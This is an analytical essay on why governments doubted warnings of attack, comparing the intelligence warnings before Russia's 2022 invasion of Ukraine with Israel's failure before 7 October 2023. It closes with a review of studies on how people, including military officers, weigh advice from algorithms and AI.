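At a summit in Rome at the end of October, Biden gave some of the intelligence to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, found an invasion plausible. On 2 November Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, privately warned Zelensky. Two weeks later Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her, but several others thought Russia was holding an exercise or trying to frighten Ukraine, and some pointed out that even the Ukrainians had doubts.

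The doubters asked for more proof. The Americans and British gave them some, but the United States does not usually share its raw intelligence, because a leak could show how it got the information. An enemy who reads a leaked transcript, for example, may work out which telephone is tapped and stop using it. When Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, pressed American diplomats for details in November, he got none. The Americans had particular reason to be careful in Kyiv, because Russia had agents inside Ukraine's security service.

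### Why the listeners doubted it

In 2003 the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. *The Road to War* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2022) quotes a Washington Post passage that describes Iraq as a shadow over all the discussions before the invasion of Ukraine. Some Europeans also remembered that, only months earlier, Washington had greatly overestimated how long the Afghan government would last.

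It was reasonable to trust American intelligence less after Iraq, but the two cases differed in ways the Europeans could see. In 2003 the intelligence had supported a war that Washington wanted, while in 2021 it predicted one that Washington was trying to prevent. Commercial satellites were also photographing the Russian army, whereas Iraq's supposed weapons had been hidden. Iraq was a fair reason to question American claims about Putin's intentions, but a poor reason to question the build-up. The French did not question the build-up, which their military intelligence service had followed closely.

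The French doubted that Putin would do something as foolish as invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, later said his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right that Russia would suffer heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the French assumed that Putin had made the same calculation, much as Stalin had assumed that Hitler reasoned as he did. Western intelligence officials had concluded in October 2021 that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, and if Putin believed that, he would have expected few losses.

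French and German officials also told Haines that Russia did not have enough troops to occupy Ukraine. This was a sensible objection. Russia had about 90,000 troops near the border in early November, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022), and it never did occupy most of the country. But the Americans expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly and change the government, which would need fewer soldiers. The force also kept growing. By early 2022, Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated that it had more than 150,000 troops and would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February. Russia had also brought up the support units needed to keep fighting, along with supplies of blood.

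Zelensky worried that public alarm would harm Ukraine. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging", and one estimate put the economic cost of the invasion scare at more than $15 billion. The risk of such harm was a good reason for him to keep quiet, but it wasn't evidence about whether Russia would invade.

Zelensky's better argument was that if the danger was as urgent as the Americans said, they should already have been sending Ukraine advanced weapons. When you can't see people's evidence, it is sensible to check whether they act on what they tell you. But this check misled Zelensky, because the Americans could believe their own warning and still have other reasons not to send the weapons.

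American officials also got some dates wrong. They thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. Kahl later mentioned these misses when he credited the Americans and British with getting the timing right in the end. The last forecasts were wrong by only days, though, and the Russian force was larger after each date than before it. Doubting the warnings was mostly reasonable in November but much harder to defend by the middle of February, because doubters had to explain why Russia would assemble field hospitals for a bluff.

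### Judging a conclusion without the evidence

Someone who cannot examine the evidence has to judge the people presenting it, and a little distrust makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a French minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an invasion. A careful intelligence service would warn of an invasion 90 per cent of the time if one was coming and 3 per cent of the time if one was not. The warning is therefore 30 times as likely if an invasion is coming, and it should raise the minister's estimate to about 77 per cent.

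Now suppose the minister sees a one-in-five chance that the service has fooled itself, as it did over Iraq, and would give the warning 90 per cent of the time whatever Russia was planning. The chance of hearing the warning when no invasion is coming is then

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 90% = 20.4%

The likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 4.4, and the minister's estimate should rise only to about 33 per cent.

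More assurances from the same service would hardly help. Even if a careful service never gave a false alarm, the minister could not put the chance of an attack above about 36 per cent while the one-in-five suspicion remained. The service has to reduce that suspicion, for example by offering evidence the minister can check elsewhere.

British support for the American warning helped less than it might have, because a minister in Paris could not easily tell whether London was confirming the American conclusion or repeating it. Britain's own agencies had gathered intelligence on Russia's intentions, but Britain and the United States had also been wrong together about Iraq.

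Even so, a one-in-three chance of a major war in Europe would be well above the action threshold for making plans.

### What the warners did to be believed

After about a month of briefings, the doubters in NATO kept their own view of the intelligence but agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022) quotes Sullivan describing the bargain: Washington would take diplomacy seriously if its allies took the planning seriously. The bargain probably achieved more than the attempts to change the doubters' minds. Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of the British armed forces, recalls in an interview with Freedman and Freedman, *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami* (2026), that on the morning of the invasion ministers were already discussing sanctions packages prepared in advance. He thinks the packages were much stronger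 than Russia had expected.

Biden also decided to publish some of the intelligence. White House officials sent the agencies the material they wanted to publish, and the agencies decided what they could release without exposing their sources. On 3 December the Washington Post published the first story, based on a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. It predicted an offensive in early 2022 with up to 175,000 troops, and showed that about half of the planned battle groups were already in place. Journalists and private researchers could check much of this against commercial satellite images.

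The claims that followed were harder to check. In January American officials said that Russia had sent operatives to fake an attack on its own side in eastern Ukraine, and was recruiting Ukrainian officials for a puppet government. On 3 February they described a Russian plan to film a fake massacre, with corpses and actors playing the mourners. If exposing the plan made Russia cancel it, the Americans would appear to have invented it.

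Blinken believed these disclosures had delayed the invasion. That is hard to confirm, since Russia attacked in winter, as the Americans had predicted in October. Gustafson and colleagues argue that governments should never rely on publishing intelligence to deter an attack. They give the disclosures more credit for helping to unite Western governments in support of Ukraine. Much of what we know about the disclosures' effects comes from the officials responsible for them, and Drezner (2023), in *What I Learned about how the U.S. Handled the Run-Up*, cautions that such oral histories always include some self-serving commentary.

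Publishing the intelligence did not persuade the leaders who doubted it. Shortly before the invasion, Kahl reportedly told Burns that there would be no invasion, and the German foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, would not believe Blinken. Publication may have made things worse in Kyiv, because Zelensky could see the harm to the economy immediately and thought the predictions might even help start a war.

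British and American officials also made personal visits. Radakin went to Moscow with the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, and told the Russian commanders that Britain thought they were about to invade. The Russians said they had no such intention. On 12 January Burns flew to Kyiv and gave Zelensky much more detail than Blinken had in November, including Russia's plan to land troops at Hostomel airport, just outside the capital. Zelensky was still frustrated that the Americans would not say more about their sources.

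On 17 February Blinken acknowledged at the UN Security Council that people remembered earlier intelligence that had proved wrong, alluding to Iraq. He said that he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one". This answered the suspicion about American motives but gave sceptics no new way to check the evidence.

The most detailed warnings came in the last two days before the invasion. On 22 February Kuleba was at the State Department in Washington when senior officials learned that Russia was about to invade. They had a message cleared for him in 15 minutes, and he received details of the Russian units, their targets and the order of the attack. He told Zelensky to prepare the country for war. French military intelligence changed its assessment only on the evening before the invasion, when NATO allies sent it new intelligence.

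### Right about the attack, wrong about the war

The governments that foresaw the invasion also expected Russia to win quickly. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country "in four to five days". American officials told journalists that 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers might die, against 3,000 to 10,000 Russians. They also offered to evacuate Zelensky. But Kyiv held, and the war was still going on more than four years later.

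In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for the Washington research centre CSIS, O'Brien calls these judgments of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality" and especially criticises the experts' certainty. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran American defence intelligence, later admitted that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". Burns has said that American analysts never doubted the Ukrainians would fight. That may be hindsight, but analysts could also have expected them to fight hard and still lose Kyiv.

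Predicting the attack and predicting the outcome required different information. Spies close to the Russian leadership could learn what Putin planned, but not whether the plan would work, because the Russian leaders were wrong about that themselves. The outcome depended on things like morale, training and command, which are much harder to assess than the number of tanks. The Americans also knew less about Ukraine than about Russia, and Gustafson and colleagues suspect that analysts were overcorrecting after expecting too much of the Afghan government.

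A listener could have worked out that the first forecast was better founded than the second only by knowing the sources of each, which Washington was hiding. The French saw that conquering Ukraine would be extremely costly but did not think Putin would try. Each government was right about one question and wrong about the other, so nobody could simply pick the one with the better record.

O'Brien argues that pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the weapons it received before the war, because experts expected the fighting to end too soon for the aid to matter. If so, that pessimism also weakened the warning, since Zelensky had taken the lack of weapons as a sign that the danger was not so urgent. In Britain, however, the intelligence strengthened the case of officials who wanted to send anti-tank missiles, which proved important in the fighting.

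### What Kyiv believed and what it prepared

Zelensky has given two explanations for how he behaved. One is that he was keeping the country calm, because if the government had sown chaos before the invasion, he later said, people would have fled and "the Russians will devour us". The other is that he did not believe a full-scale invasion was coming. He said this in a podcast interview reported by NV (2026), where he also argued that Ukraine's partners should have acted to prevent the war. Both explanations are probably true. Fear of panic explains his public statements, but not why he reportedly told Biden that the Russians were not going to invade.

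Other Ukrainians believed more of the warning. In November 2021 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February, and that his estimate nearly matched the Americans'. Some preparations did not require Zelensky to alarm the public. The intelligence services made contingency plans and held an exercise. American specialists arrived in December to look for Russian intrusions in military and transport networks, and in January the Americans approved a secure line between Ukraine's armed forces and the American command in Germany.

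Ukraine kept some of its preparations secret even from friendly governments. Wallace sent a junior minister to Kyiv with orders not to come home until he had seen the defence plans. The plans he brought back looked to Radakin like "a set of crayon drawings". The British learned later that the Ukrainians had been hiding their real plans. An outsider judging by what Ukraine showed would therefore have underestimated how prepared it was.

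Valery Zaluzhny, the commander of the armed forces, wanted to mobilise faster, but political leaders held him back. Zelensky feared that a full mobilisation would cause panic and let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight.

The Ukrainians also prepared for the wrong attack. Many of their commanders expected the main fighting to be in Donbas, where they had been fighting since 2014. They took the Russian forces north of Kyiv for a diversion and thought the ground there was unsuitable for an offensive. As a result, the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians by about 12 to 1 in the north when the invasion began, and achieved tactical surprise at Hostomel, the airport that Burns had named six weeks earlier. Ukrainian troops counter-attacked there and inflicted crippling losses on the Russian airborne forces, which ended Russia's hope of taking Kyiv quickly.

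## Israel's reforms after 1973 and the attack of 7 October 2023

Israel spent half a century studying its 1973 failure. On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, broke through the border fence and overran army bases and villages. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

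*50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) reports that shortly before the attack, senior defence officials marked the anniversary of the 1973 war with speeches in which they insisted that Israeli intelligence had learned to think differently. But two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, sent his unit a letter warning that the error of 1973 could recur (NIPP, 2024).

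### What Israel changed after 1973

After the war, the Mossad and the foreign ministry built up their own research staffs, ending AMAN's monopoly on assessing intelligence for the government. A prime minister could now compare assessments, which made it harder for one intelligence chief to act as gatekeeper. Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, writes in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* that the agencies competed to challenge each other's assumptions. Bar admits they partly wanted the politicians' attention, but thinks the rivalry improved their work.

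AMAN also set up a unit to argue against its own conclusions. The unit's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". As Bar describes the method, a devil's advocate starts from a hypothesis, even a far-fetched one, and lists the signs that would appear if it were coming true, whereas analysts usually start from incoming reports and ask what they mean. In 1973, an officer ordered to assume a joint attack would have had to consider the Egyptian and Syrian build-ups together.

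The third reform protected dissent. Under what Bar calls the "Other Opinion" system, analysts who disagreed with the official view could send a dissenting one to someone above their immediate superior. This was meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, whose reports on the Egyptian exercise never got past his commander.

### The plan called Jericho Wall

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to army findings reported by DW. Yahya Sinwar, who became Hamas's leader in Gaza in 2017, did the most to develop the plan.

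Israel obtained several versions of Hamas's attack plan. In 2016 the defence minister, Avigdor Liberman, signed a top-secret memorandum based on an early version. It predicted that Hamas would try to take hostages and occupy one or more Israeli communities. Israel obtained another version in 2018, which military intelligence judged unrealistic, according to Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a more detailed and practical plan, which the Israelis code-named Jericho Wall.

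Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman of The New York Times described this document in an article in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*. The document was about 40 pages long and gave no date for the attack. The plan was for Hamas to open with a barrage of rockets and use drones to disable the cameras and automatic machine guns along the border. Fighters on foot, on motorcycles and on paragliders would then break through the barrier at 60 points and capture the headquarters of the Gaza Division, the army unit that guarded the border. Hamas followed the plan closely on 7 October.

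The document circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders. They thought Hamas could send only a few dozen raiders into Israel, but hundreds came. In 2022 the Gaza Division's analysts wrote that Hamas was planning a raid "unprecedented in its scope", but that they could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan. They called the plan a "compass", meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but had not got there.

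That was a fair reading in 2022, since armies write many plans they never use. But it implied that the division should watch for signs that Hamas was getting closer, and it gave the division a good reason to tell new commanders about the plan. When Herzi Halevi visited the southern command in January 2023 as the new chief of staff, nobody briefed him on it. He learned of Jericho Wall only in late October, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. Bergman and Goldman could not establish whether the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had seen it.

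### The analyst's emails

On 6 July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200 wrote to a group of intelligence specialists about a Hamas exercise in which dozens of commandos had practised shooting down Israeli aircraft, taking over a kibbutz and a military training base, and killing all the cadets. Senior Hamas commanders had watched. The fighters had used the same Quran verse that appeared at the top of the Jericho Wall document.

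She argued that Hamas was building the ability to carry out the plan. An officer in the Gaza Division praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote, "In short, let's wait patiently." Some of her colleagues took her side. She replied that the plan was designed to start a war and was "not just a raid on a village", and added that a scenario had also seemed imaginary in 1973.

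At the end of September 2023 the analyst contacted the division again about unusual activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. The division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, told her that a raid was unlikely and decided to discuss it after Sukkot, the week-long Jewish festival that ended on 6 October. In an email from about this time, quoted by IDA, she wrote that the Hamas plan was "no longer a plan only on paper." Israel's High Court allowed the press to name Amidror in October 2026.

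Unit 8200 also produced a report called "Detailed End-to-End Raid Training". According to Lawfare, the report described drills against a mock army outpost and warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, about the number it took.

These descriptions of the attack were remarkably good but omitted its timing. Bergman and Goldman note that the analyst did not predict imminent war in any of her summer emails that they saw. She also did not dispute the common view that Sinwar did not want a war. Her July warning was about what Hamas could do, so an officer who accepted all of it could still have thought there was no hurry.

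The head of the devil's advocate unit did address what Hamas wanted. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Israel's Channel 12, reports that he warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were papers addressed to all senior decision-makers in the army and government. As far as these reports show, though, he did not predict an invasion. The analyst who had described the attack had not said it was near.

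### The last night

Israeli intelligence picked up the first signs at about 9 p.m. on 6 October, nine and a half hours before the attack, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Members of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were switching on Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Ilnai (2026) explains in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had spent years getting these cards into Gaza. Ilnai calls them an "insurance policy", the phrase officials had used for the listening devices in Egypt.

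This time the warning signal came through, but the officers who received it discounted it. The Shin Bet's investigation found that a similar number of SIM cards had come on at the same time in 2022 and nothing had followed, according to Michigan Public (2025). Officers in the south also had a list of signs that should precede a Nukhba raid. According to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024), the key item on the list concerned the fighters themselves, not their SIM cards, so the activation did not raise the alarm.

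The comparison with 2022 may have been badly misleading. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army learned from documents and prisoners captured during the war that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. If the SIM cards came on in the autumn of 2022 because Hamas was preparing an attack that it then called off, the earlier episode was a reason for alarm. Nobody in Israel knew that at the time, just as nobody knew in May 1973 why Sadat had stood down.

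Halevi's staff telephoned him at 3:20 a.m., and an aide told him that all the intelligence officials agreed that Hamas was behaving routinely. Halevi wrote down, "Do not think this is nothing." On a call ten minutes later, Yaron Finkelman, who headed the southern command, put the chance of an attack in the next few hours at almost zero. A later military investigation found that officers had explained the activity in Gaza as an exercise or as preparation for an Israeli attack. AMAN had used nearly the same explanations in 1973, the first for Egypt and the second for Syria.

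Halevi ordered some precautions anyway. He approved an extra drone, asked for troops at Zikim beach and at the mouth of a known Hamas tunnel, and told Finkelman that if anything happened, it would happen in the morning. But he also wanted the army to move quietly, because Hamas might guess from its movements that Israel was watching the SIM cards. The Shin Bet also worried that visible preparations would start a fight by mistake. Shlomi Binder, then head of the army's operations division, told a senior air force officer about the signs and asked him to do nothing conspicuous. The officer went back to sleep, and the sirens woke him at 6:30.

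Halevi's subordinates then did only part of what he had asked. No ground force went to the tunnel. Finkelman sent no extra soldiers to Zikim because a squad already went there every morning, and 19 people died at the beach that day. At 4:30 a.m. Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, briefed his deputies, and the service sent a team south that was far too small for the attack that followed.

The commanders had reason to protect the SIM cards, because if they revealed the source over a false alarm, they would not have it for the next true one. But this justified avoiding only the precautions that Hamas could see. Hamas could not have noticed an air force officer staying awake, and the army could have readied soldiers inside their bases without moving them to the fence. The Agranat Commission had criticised Zeira on this point in its final report, writing that "the existence of the sources is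 not an end in itself". Ilnai found that the army had still not written any rules on when to risk a source.

### A second Concept

The army later said it had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Officers thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza, and that Israel had deterred it. Many also believed that it could not mount a large assault. These beliefs resemble the Concept of 1973.

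| | The Concept in 1973 | The view of Hamas in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the enemy wanted | Egypt would wait until it had long-range air power, and Syria would wait for Egypt | Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and feared Israel's response |
| What the enemy could do | Egypt could not yet strike deep into Israel | Hamas could send a few dozen raiders across the border |
| Main evidence | Secret Egyptian documents and Marwan's early reports | Hamas's apparent restraint and its requests for work permits in Israel |
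| Evidence against | Marwan's later reports and the build-ups on both fronts | Jericho Wall, the exercises and the SIM cards |
| Protection if the belief was wrong | About two days' warning, to call up the reserves | An early warning, the fence and the troops behind it |

The Concept contained a condition that someone could check, even though Sadat had stopped caring about it, whereas Israel's view of Hamas contained none. Every quiet month seemed to support that view, and Hamas knew this. Ali Barakeh, a Hamas leader, said after the attack that the group had made Israelis think it was "busy with governing Gaza". The Israeli army found the same pattern of deception.

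Officers could also use each half of the newer belief to dismiss evidence against the other. They could say that Hamas was not able to carry out the plan for a huge attack that Israel had obtained, and when the exercises showed that Hamas was becoming able, they could say that it did not want a war. To weaken the belief, someone had to combine the evidence of Hamas's ability with the evidence of its intent. The analyst and the devil's advocate had each supplied one of these.

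Israel had also gone back to relying on warning. Shapira quotes a 2019 proposal for the country's security doctrine, in which Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff, and Gabi Siboni wrote that timely warning "eliminates the need for constant readiness". Zeira's promise to the army had the same effect in 1973.

Scholars disagree about how closely 2023 resembles 1973. Milshtein and NIPP both think the surprise of 2023 was worse in one respect, since Israel's leaders in 1973 had at least discussed the danger of an attack on both fronts. Bar sees the two as more alike. He argues that Israeli intelligence knew Hamas very well, as its quick recovery showed, so the attack was an ordinary surprise by a familiar enemy that only looked unimaginable. Jericho Wall supports Bar's view because the scenario had been in Israeli files for years, although the commanders who took the calls that night were thinking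 about a beach and a tunnel instead.

### The army's investigations and the missing inquiry

The army published its first findings in February 2025, after 18 investigations at General Staff level, according to Ynetnews. It listed four beliefs that 7 October had proved wrong: that Israel could "manage" the conflict with Hamas, that Hamas would not launch a large surprise invasion, that intelligence would give early warning, and that the fence and its troops could stop an attack. The army had kept a unit to question such beliefs since the 1970s. Even so, the investigators found no meaningful attempt over the years to question these four, according to Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*.

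Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, quotes a military official who told journalists, "We did not even imagine such a scenario." That can hardly be true of the officers who had read Jericho Wall and called it imaginary. In November 2025, a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman came closer to the truth by naming a "lack of engagement" with the plan among the causes of the disaster. The panel reviewed 25 inquiries and identified six main causes, Lappin reports in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*.

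Binder, who now heads military intelligence, has concluded that it did too little research on Hamas as a military force. He has adopted proposals to revise the lists of warning signs and expand the units that collect intelligence. Another retired general, Roni Numa, was still leading a separate investigation into Jericho Wall in July 2026. He blames overreliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Some officers have lost their posts, and the army released Amidror from service in September 2026.

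This evidence needs to be read with some care, because the army was investigating itself and did not examine political leaders, as Firstpost's *Israeli military misread Hamas, was unprepared for Oct 7 raids, says IDF* points out. Army intelligence sources have stressed that the whole country failed to consider a mass invasion, which is probably true but also convenient for them. Much of the other evidence comes from leaks, and people leak what suits them. Some early claims turned out to be wrong, including the first assessments that Israeli intelligence had received no warnings at all, which Wyss (2024) recalls in *The October 7 Attack*.

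In late November 2026, more than three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. Under Israeli law, such a commission can summon witnesses, and the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members. Netanyahu opposed letting judicial officials choose the members. In July 2026 his coalition passed the first reading of a bill to create a six-member committee instead, while the opposition boycotted the vote, according to *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts* (Ettinger, 2026).

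The election of 27 October 2026 changed the balance in parliament. On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill from Eisenkot's party to create a state commission. This was a preliminary reading, and the bill still needed three more. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the commission would have five members and have to publish an interim report within a year. According to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026), Eisenkot was then trying to form a government, partly through talks with Netanyahu's party, Likud, which disputed the commission's scope and membership.

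The inquiry would cover events from August 2014 to January 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. This period includes Eisenkot's own years as chief of staff, when the 2018 version of the plan arrived.

### Did the reforms help?

The protection for dissent came closest to working. Unlike Siman-Tov, the Unit 8200 analyst put her case to a group of specialists, argued with an officer who outranked her and got an answer. But the answer came from the officer whose judgment she was questioning, and he could put the subject off until after a holiday. It would have helped if a second officer, with no stake in the division's earlier assessment, had been able to order a closer look.

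The devil's advocates had a harder problem, because a unit whose job is to disagree will often disagree when nothing is wrong, and its readers learn to discount it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a unit writes an alarming paper in 80 per cent of the months before an attack and in 60 per cent of quiet months. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so a minister who put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent before reading the paper should put it at less than 3 per cent afterwards.

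Leaders can get more from such a unit by checking its reasons than by counting its conclusion as a vote. They can also notice when its habits change. Four warnings in three weeks may have been unusual, and if so, they deserved more attention than the unit's papers normally did. But the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, so readers had little reason to think the army valued it.

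Of the reforms, competition between agencies failed most clearly. On the last night, military intelligence, the southern command and the Shin Bet all agreed, and Halevi took their agreement as reassurance. But they had much the same evidence and started from the same belief about Hamas, so their agreement was little better evidence than one of their judgments alone. Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, argue that the agencies deferred to the prevailing view. Uri Bar-Joseph, in an interview with Milshtein, says that many officers in AMAN saw the danger in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong along with its chief. The reforms were designed to guard against a stubborn chief, and they helped much less when nearly everyone agreed with him.

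The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) reopens the question of which Israeli body should be responsible for warning of war. Moving the job to another agency would help only if that agency started from different assumptions.

Judging the reforms by 2023 alone would be unfair, because nobody keeps a list of the surprises they prevented. Stein (2024) cites a report in the newspaper Haaretz that military intelligence foiled a major Hamas raid in 2014. Former officers also told Ilnai that they knew the invasion plan of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and watched it closely. So the same agencies, with the reforms in place, could take the threat of a raid seriously. The reforms' contribution is unclear, since neither account credits the devil's advocates or a dissenting analyst. The long gap between the surprises of 1973 and 2023 is also weak evidence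 that the reforms worked, because Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and Syria would not fight alone.

The attack is also a doubtful example of a political leader refusing a warning. Jericho Wall and the analyst's emails may never have reached Netanyahu, and Ilnai's account of the last night includes no call to the prime minister. The clearest case of a warning sent to political leaders is the pair of papers that the devil's advocate addressed to the government in September. A commission that can summon witnesses could find out whether any minister read them.

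## How people have treated surprising advice from AI

So far the adviser has always been a person, even when the evidence came from a radar set or a satellite. Psychologists have also spent decades studying how people treat advice from a formula or computer. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that statistical formulas made better predictions than human experts. The experts were sceptical, and many psychologists came to assume that people distrust machines.

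### Two results that seem to conflict

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this distrust in five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the actual results. Everyone then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the model's next predictions or their own.

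People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. They forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's. A system that warns of war would face the same problem. If it correctly estimates a 10 per cent chance of attack, there will be no attack nine times out of ten, and the system will look wrong.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. In one of their six experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The experiment measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

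weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is then advised that the answer is 163, and changes their guess to 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people.

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different choices. Logg and colleagues compared two outside advisers, and nobody had seen either make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly made people choose between the model and their own judgment, and participants who had not seen the model perform usually chose the model. People are often willing to listen to a machine, but they trust themselves too much and quickly lose faith in the machine once they see it fail.

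For a leader with experienced advisers, the most worrying result is from Logg and colleagues' last experiment, which compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Two reviews from 2025 combined many such studies. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied a lot with the setting. The other covered more than 160 studies. Its co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and when the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. A leader might well think that neither condition holds for a decision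 about war, since every crisis looks unique. In this theory, people's preference depends on how capable they think the AI is, which may have little relation to how capable it really is.

### Soldiers identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile after seeing pictures of them for a few seconds. A human analyst or an AI then gave participants advice, which was correct about half the time, and they could change their answer.

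People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little have learned enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. Changing an answer could mean accepting good or bad advice, so these figures don't measure how well each group used the advice.

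In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, the cadets changed a correct answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These are shares of all rounds with AI advice. Counting only the rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for things like age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed its advice 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent.

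They also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of the time respectively. They conclude that training may protect people from bad advice without making them readier to accept good advice. This would be an important finding, but the figures probably don't support it. The percentages come from 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that each group should have had. So the count seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with an answer that was already correct, and people who kept their answer in those rounds weren't rejecting advice.

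The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, though the military training may not be the cause. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill.

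The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference.

Kahn and colleagues also discuss a real case from 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed it was hostile.

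### Senior officers and forecasters

The most senior people in these studies were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States will draw its future generals and admirals. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) asked them to imagine a large war in which the army used a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario, which varied in factors such as how accurate the technology was, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

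On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

That officer's comment suggests that some people would resist even a system with an excellent record, but on average the officers trusted more accurate systems more. The study is weaker evidence about advice than its title suggests. The officers learned from the scenarios how the technology had performed, which a leader deciding whether to believe a warning cannot know, and they never had to choose between the AI's judgment and their own.

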